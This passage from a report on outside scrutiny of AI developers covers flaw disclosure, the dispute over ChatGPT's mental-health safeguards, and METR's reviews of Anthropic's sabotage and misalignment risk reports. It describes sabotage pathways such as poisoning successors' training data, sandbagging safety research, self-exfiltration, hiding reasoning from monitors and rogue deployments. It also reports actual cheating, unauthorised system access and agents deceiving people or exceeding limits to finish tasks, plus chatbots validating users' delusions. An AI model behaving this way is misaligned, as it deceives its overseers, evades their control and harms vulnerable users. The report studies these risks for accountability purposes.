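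Researcher access programmes also depend on the developer's choice. Some provide free credits or deeper access to released models. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Researchers also lacked clear guidance on whether they could publish their findings, methods or prompts. Some shared sensitive results only with close contacts, which kept dangerous details private but made the work harder to reproduce.

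### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In conventional software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes. AI researchers have had no settled equivalent. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told an October 2024 workshop that his process amounted to writing a paper and posting it online, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, presented coordinated flaw disclosure as an alternative. Longpre and others took up the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which HackerOne lists among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbour.

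Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, have since built a reporting system along these lines. Combined with the deadlines customary in software security, the process would run as follows:

1. The researcher reports the flaw. The FLARE-AI form begins by asking whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. Other reports need only six fields, with up to 30 for people who can supply more.
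2. The developer triages the report, which means reproducing the flaw and deciding how urgent it is. To do this well it needs the exact model version and how the researcher reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name.
3. Other affected developers receive the report. *FLARE-AI* describes software that can send one report to several companies, security agencies and databases, if the researcher agrees. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a subscription system, in which Meta, for instance, would automatically get every report tagged with the name of one of its models.
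4. The researcher keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days in software security, while the developers work on a fix.
5. The researcher publishes once the period is over, leaving out anything that would be illegal to release.

Current practice is weakest at the third step. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Eight of the systems had some form of coordination between organisations, but there was little evidence that AI developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors. Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company. A researcher who finds a flaw common to several models may therefore give up after the first report, leaving the flaw unfixed in the other models.

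FLARE-AI could remove much of that work, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on its design. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and a form cannot make a company act. The 90-day period may also be poorly suited to AI. A developer can often patch a program by changing a few lines, but retraining a model may reduce a harmful behaviour without eliminating it. Publishing on day 90 could expose a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, while waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing.

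Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish security flaws and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. But it asks them to disclose nothing until they receive its written confirmation, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets no deadline for giving it. This leaves the company with a lot of control over when researchers can publish. A fixed deadline would make their right to publish more secure.

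### What outside testing cannot reach

An outsider with an ordinary account can test only the models the developer has released. Companies use some models internally for weeks or months before release, and may never release others. Safe harbours and disclosure forms do not give outsiders access to those models or to versions of released models without refusal training. A tester without white-box access can also detect only the failures that appear in a model's outputs.

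Earlier checkpoints are usually out of reach too, which makes it hard to check a developer's claim to have fixed a problem. If a developer says that new training halved some harmful behaviour, researchers who tested the old version before the developer withdrew it can repeat their prompts on the new one to check whether the behaviour has become rarer. But they cannot tell whether the training was responsible, because the developer may have changed a filter or the model's hidden instructions at the same time. Researchers who started after the old version was withdrawn cannot make the comparison.

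Outside testing reveals little about the developer's conduct. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard failed on a particular day. The developer's incident files would show whether its staff already knew about the weakness, how many others had reported it, and whether anyone reconsidered a decision under the company's safety framework as a result. Anthropic promises people who report security flaws that it will evaluate their findings, confirm any vulnerability and take steps to fix it, but it does not promise them the records that would show whether the fix worked.

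## ChatGPT and mental health: a dispute over whether safeguards worked

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT earlier that month had cut poor responses to distressed users by 65% to 80%. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, had already sued the company. Journalists had also reported on people who became delusional over weeks of conversation with the chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that researchers have yet to establish that chatbots cause such cases, popularly called "AI psychosis". OpenAI was testing whether its own update had worked, and it held nearly all the data that anyone would need to dispute the result.

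### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show possible signs of each of three problems in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted those shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
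|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can count in more than one row. To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each problem and how the model should respond, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. A detection system then flagged matching conversations in real traffic. OpenAI called the results its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

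OpenAI responded mainly with new training for GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating the model's responses. OpenAI measured the effect in three ways. It published the automated results as compliance scores, such as a rise from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania. This report converts those scores into falls in the failure rate.

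| Fall in undesired responses | Live traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures show an improvement, which counts in OpenAI's favour. But the clinicians, the only human judges, found the smallest improvement in every row, and they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI gave no clinician comparison of the August and October versions of GPT-5, so the human ratings do not isolate the effect of the update. The clinicians also agreed with each other about a response only 71% to 77% of the time.

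The live-traffic figures have the right baseline, but around the same time OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. Any of these changes could have contributed to the fall.

Language models graded the automated tests. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A new model that was no better overall, but failed on different cases, would also score higher. OpenAI acknowledged that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A rise from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement for a typical user.

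Most later figures measure other things. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimates of how many were in distress. That October, the company said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

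### How far the estimate could move

OpenAI did not publish the detection system's error rates, which matter greatly for something this rare. In a footnote, the company compared the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose the 0.07% is simply the share of users whom the system flagged. Some of them will be false positives, people with no signs of psychosis or mania. The system will also miss some people who do have signs, and its recall is the share of them that it finds. The true share is then

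(flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

The error rates below are assumptions, chosen only to show how sensitive the estimate is.

| Assumed false-positive rate | People with signs, if recall is 100% | People with signs, if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 0.01% | 480,000 | 960,000 |
| 0.05% | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| 0.07% | about 0 | about 0 |

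With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the system would wrongly flag one healthy user in 2,000, or about 400,000 people a week. If it also caught every real case, five of every seven flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, for instance by having people check a sample of the flagged conversations, but it did not say so.

The same errors could affect the claimed improvement. If OpenAI used similar flags to choose the conversations in which it measured a 65% fall, many of those conversations might involve people who were never in crisis. The model could have improved much more for them than for the users OpenAI was most worried about.

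Outsiders also lacked the test prompts, a series of estimates over time and any data on outcomes. Conversation logs record what people typed, but rarely whether they later went to hospital or recovered. A fall in undesired responses is therefore a proxy for a fall in harm. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the wider lack of knowledge on the companies' deliberate opacity, but also notes that cause is hard to establish. People in distress may seek out chatbots, so even perfect usage data would not show that a chatbot had made someone ill.

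### Adler and the clinicians

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, challenged the company in the New York Times the day after its announcement. In the essay, which DT Next also published as *Moral hazard*, he called the statistics a small step and objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons needed to show whether things had improved. He asked for regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's earlier warning that AI companies tend to share information suggesting "they are on top of mental health impacts".

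Adler was right that OpenAI gave no earlier figures for the shares. It had compared the model's behaviour before and after the update, but not how many people were in distress. OpenAI had partly answered his request in its announcement, where it warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its tools were still changing. The warning is reasonable, but OpenAI could address the problem by also running each new version of the detection system on an old sample of conversations.

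Adler had also analyzed one complete conversation as an outsider. Over three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a mathematics that could take down the internet. Adler obtained his full conversation with ChatGPT and labeled messages in it with classifiers, programs that OpenAI had helped develop and had made public. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. So OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged the conversation. Outsiders cannot tell from one log how often this happens, or whether OpenAI was using the classifiers on live traffic.

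Several mental health professionals raised a different objection. According to the extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, they told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with the 0.07%, which counts people showing signs of an emergency in a single week, but it suggests that the weekly figure is a poor measure of how many users are vulnerable.

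In an April 2026 American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 15% reported patients who had developed distorted thinking or delusions, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. This figure is a share of psychologists, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's figure, which is a share of users.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety systems lead, acknowledged to Platformer that the company needed to do "a lot more work with the experts" on how best to connect people with help. He suggested that a button for messaging an emergency contact might work better than displaying a phone number.

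### Independent tests

Researchers outside the company have mostly tested chatbots on simulated users, which avoids exposing anyone in crisis to a bad answer and lets the researchers publish everything. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), for example, includes the yes-or-no questions used to score replies, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion.

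The largest of these tests, published in August 2026 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from several companies. Many of the users were deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested that the user was writing about their own death.

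This is good evidence that chatbots have improved, and it supports the direction of OpenAI's claim. It doesn't confirm the 65%, because Transluce measured different behaviour in invented users. Transluce also could not test GPT-4o as most people had used it. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). Only the version for developers remained, and it may have behaved differently.

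Transluce had unusual help from AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how real people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let it compare their consumer apps with the developer versions. Transluce published the transcripts, the scoring rules and a template of the legal agreements it had signed. РБК-Україна's *Провал захисту ШІ* reported that OpenAI welcomed the results as progress and promised to keep working with researchers.

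In a smaller study, *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) examined how models responded as a user's delusions grew. GPT-4o was slow and inconsistent in recognising the problem. OpenAI's newer Instant and Thinking models recognised it but tried to provide the help themselves, without adequate safeguarding. A test that measures only whether a model reinforces delusions could miss this failure and give the newer models a good score.

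Outsiders have also proposed remedies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program rates how delusional a user's latest message is and passes the score to the chatbot, which takes it into account. The researchers simulated conversations with and without the score. This is the right kind of comparison for testing an intervention, but only OpenAI could run it on ChatGPT's real users.

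In October 2026, OpenAI disputed an outside test of ChatGPT for Teens, which is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had created more than a dozen test accounts and found that alerts often came late or not at all, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a child's can take hours, so most of the testing might have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert.

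OpenAI's records should show when each account's alerts became active and when each test conversation happened. Releasing those times, with the group's consent, would probably settle the point without exposing any real teenager. On the same day, OpenAI published its first figures on teenage use, which showed that the user paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations with a break reminder. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have paused or stopped anyway.

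### Courts and regulators

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other before trial, a process called discovery. If they disagree about what is relevant, a judge decides.

The Raines' amended complaint alleges that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and weakened protections against self-harm to keep users engaged. Proving this would take internal test schedules and records of decisions. System cards leave out this kind of evidence of how policies are implemented. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Much of the public knowledge about the case comes from his chat logs, which his parents had before they sued. Other families have had fewer records. In a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, the victim's estate alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over her son's full conversations with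 ChatGPT.

Discovery also lets a company investigate the people suing it. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with any photographs, videos and eulogies, according to a document that the Financial Times saw and Platformer described. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". OpenAI later said it seeks only information relevant to a case. Such requests could discourage other families with good evidence from suing.

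By February 2026 a court had combined several of the mental-health cases into a single California proceeding. Digital Trends reported that at least 13 suits over GPT-4o had been filed by October, and later that month Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, an overview of the litigation, still relies on complaints and quoted chats rather than internal test results.

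The largest known order for ChatGPT conversations came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

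A sample that size would interest psychiatrists too. If each conversation had at least one message and OpenAI's 0.01% figure applied, the sample would contain at least 2,000 messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But a protective order in the case restricts the use of confidential evidence to the litigation and limits who may read it, typically to the lawyers, their experts and the court. An expert who found a serious flaw in a company's safeguards could describe it in a sealed report but might be unable to publish it. The public may learn more if the evidence comes up at trial or a judge agrees to unseal it, though a settlement can prevent both.

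Regulators can demand records without suing. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, monitor that harm after release and reduce it. Outsiders had been asking similar questions, but the companies are legally required to answer the FTC. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

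The answers go to the FTC, which must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Researchers usually have to wait for a report that combines several companies' answers. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024. After a similar delay, most of the AI models studied would be obsolete.

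### Other ways to share usage data

Regular transparency reports would be the simplest alternative. They would contain totals rather than conversations, so the privacy risk would be low as long as the company did not break the totals down into groups small enough to identify individuals. OpenAI already publishes aggregated data on how ChatGPT use changes over time, as in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so a quarterly series on distress looks feasible. Readers would still have to trust the company's definitions and counting.

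Users can also donate their own chat logs without needing the developer's permission. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. These figures do not measure how common harmful conversations are, because the researchers chose people who reported harm. The logs would be useful for checking how many known cases a company's detection system catches.

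Donated chat logs carry a greater privacy risk than a table of totals. A long conversation may identify its author even after researchers remove the name, and it often includes details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Someone who donates logs soon after a crisis may also regret it.

If companies shared data directly with researchers, it could cover ordinary users as well as those who report harm. European law gives vetted researchers a right to some platform data, but elsewhere they mostly depend on the company's consent. Transluce has published a privacy-preserving dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Sharing full conversations would allow much closer checks, but users may not know that their conversations are being shared, and a leak could reveal their private thoughts.

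Researchers could estimate the rate of false alarms if OpenAI let outside clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations on its own systems, with names removed, and publish only how many showed real signs of psychosis or mania. If 29% did, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Finding the cases that the system misses would be harder. If it missed 0.07% of users, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include only about seven such cases, and the clinicians would have to read thousands of other people's private conversations to find them.

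## METR's reviews of unpublished evidence

A company that won't publish its evidence can still let an outsider read it in confidence and publish conclusions about it, as METR has done several times. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about the risks of its models, and in May 2026 it published an assessment of four companies. The reviews and the assessment drew on material that the public has never seen, and the companies had a say in how much of it METR could publish.

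### What a risk report claims

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. It gives reviewers premises to dispute because it has to connect test results to a conclusion, while a system card mostly lists results. Anthropic's first risk report was a pilot about sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

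METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lays out the argument. Anthropic listed nine pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors, do poor safety research on purpose or copy itself out of the company. Anthropic then made three general claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
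- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

If these claims hold, Opus 4 would be unlikely to attempt a complicated plot or get away with one. The first claim describes a lack of ability, so the argument weakens as models improve.

Anthropic's later reports also covered automated research and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section alone of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight main claims. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026).

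METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the risk in all five reviews, but it often criticized the reasoning. For the review of October 2026, the table relies on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which has a heading to the effect that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

| Review | Subject | METR on Anthropic's case | METR on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
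| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues | Very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Several claims weak without more analysis | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Evidence inadequate | Very low |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models of July 2026 | Methodology questioned | Low |
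| November 2026 | Automated research by the same models | Early-warning threshold plausibly crossed | Low |

### Evidence beyond the public text

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an internal team's critical review of it. METR also received sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the policy-implementation evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds.

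METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for instance that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability. To catch misstatements, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. METR had managed only one interview by the time of publication. METR found no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence that the company's answers were accurate.

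METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the risk report. One of METR's assumptions was that training had not pushed the model to make its chain of thought look innocent. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It later described how it had addressed the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without METR's question, Anthropic might have published a mistaken premise that no reader could have detected.

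Anthropic shared estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These helped METR judge how large the jump in ability was likely to be, but METR had no direct way to verify them.

For the Opus 4.6 report, METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and sent the company more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the answers, not all of which favoured Anthropic. The company had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, but it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. It also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the model was probably worse at this than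 reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR also reviewed the redactions in both sabotage reports. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable both times, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage about Opus 4.6 with little downside. Readers still can't see the removed text, but they learn that an outside reviewer has read it and whether that reviewer thought it mattered.

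Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. But Anthropic supplied extensive other data for the November review. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR's work that autumn drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with the company's researchers.

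### Where METR disagreed

METR's main objection to the pilot was that Opus 4 might reason about bad goals "instinctually", without mentioning them in its chain of thought. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the model could hide such motives, because it would have to work out how to hide them without any written reasoning. METR replied that training could instil a simple habit of leaving such thoughts out, without the model planning to. METR considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

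By the time of Opus 4.6, METR was more concerned about evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour in an artificial scenario is weak evidence if the model knows the scenario is artificial. METR also pointed to real misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had checked the two models differently.

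Anthropic's evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of its own staff. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. The sample is also so small that, even if the 16 were randomly selected and answered sincerely, the 95% confidence interval for the share of staff who would say yes extends to about 19%.

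METR (2026) was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. It thought the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic's argument did not cover. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

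METR had made a similar allowance in March, when it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without major incidents. Such evidence is reasonable to use, but its value depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a test in January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident, and the company found it in August only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic had not known about the incident when METR wrote its review, though it happened in a misconfigured test and does not overturn METR's view of catastrophic risk.

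The disagreement in November concerned Anthropic's own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public text would have found it much harder to dispute Anthropic's judgement, because the relevant evidence was about the company's internal research.

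### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR. An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23.

In March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report. One significant issue was that Anthropic had not made clear how capable a model would have to be to carry out sabotage. METR had wanted claims specific enough for a test to disprove.

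METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions of that report, so readers can see which faults Anthropic corrected and which remained. In May it also published both an original and an updated review, and recommended the original because it assessed the report as Anthropic had first written it. In the updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR took account of the changes Anthropic was expected to make and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

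METR could also propose remedies. During the pilot, it recommended avoiding unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. For Opus 4.6, METR advised setting aside some alignment tests that Anthropic would never use to improve a model, because a model can do well on familiar tests without being safer in general. METR could challenge Anthropic's claims about safeguards, but it mostly had to rely on Anthropic's own results. For the pilot, it considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own dataset, but decided that the behaviours in the dataset were too different from those the monitors were meant to detect.

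### Outside review in Anthropic's policy

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026. It requires a risk report every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic says in the policy that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of these reports. This states an aim, so outsiders have little to hold the company to if a report goes unreviewed.

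Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can also request an external review. The trust had not done so for the August report, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still reviewed two sections of that report under arrangements with Anthropic.

Those reviews came out on October 20 and November 5, but the August report only covered the situation up to July 15. METR's doubt about the early-warning threshold therefore became public nearly four months after that date, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Reviews this late can improve the next risk report, but they can't inform most decisions about the models they cover.

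### The Frontier Risk Report

When METR reviews a risk report, the developer has already chosen the questions and most of the evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced a broader plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Assessing whole companies would also cover their unreleased models.

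The first attempt was a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on May 19, describes how it worked:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw chain of thought.
2. Each company also provided non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.
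3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could ask METR to remove or anonymise the rest. Until it had approved any disclosure, it could also leave the pilot without METR telling the public.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

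METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence for each.

**Means.** METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, they could finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were considerably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public information and the companies' accounts of internal use. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code.

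METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimates were that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR published the survey separately and gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The survey is weaker evidence than the completed projects because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

**Motive.** METR collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests, in which agents had sometimes cheated. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations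 of misbehaviour, which seems sensible given its concerns about agents recognising when they are being tested.

**Opportunity.** Monitoring is more likely to work if a model has to write out its reasoning. METR concluded from information about the models' design that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through many steps without a chain of thought. It also measured how well models did on four benchmarks with reasoning switched off. It found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although their quality varied. METR staff have also stress-tested the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI.

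Part of the case for monitoring depended on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Even if those statements are true, training could still have created unintended pressure of the kind Anthropic found in 2025 after first calling it negligible.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

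### Approval of evidence without control of the text

In its statement on redactions, METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR itself judged what was important. The companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main points, and METR did not flag each removal. How far readers can rely on the conclusions therefore depends on how far they trust METR's judgement of what mattered.

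A company that disliked its private report could also have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. All four named participants stayed to the end, but others may have started and left. For example, xAI has given METR model access for other work but is not among the four, and readers cannot tell whether it declined, withdrew or was never asked.

METR takes no payment, but it relies on the companies for model access and free tokens (the units in which they measure model use), which any of them could stop providing. METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships and that this influenced the offer of a silent exit and its relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, although readers deciding which developer to trust might have wanted such comparisons.

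METR disclosed most of these problems itself and stood by its conclusions. It said it had left out some unflattering claims, but only ones that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. These are fair replies for a first attempt, particularly as no company had to take part.

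The lack of company control over the text was an improvement. For the Opus 4.6 review in March, Anthropic could veto publication, and METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. METR said then that it wanted to limit company control over such reviews to redactions. Anthropic still had the same veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed their terms before Anthropic announced deeper access for evaluators. It did not use the veto or redact anything.

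A company's control over evidence can matter a great deal even when it doesn't control the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

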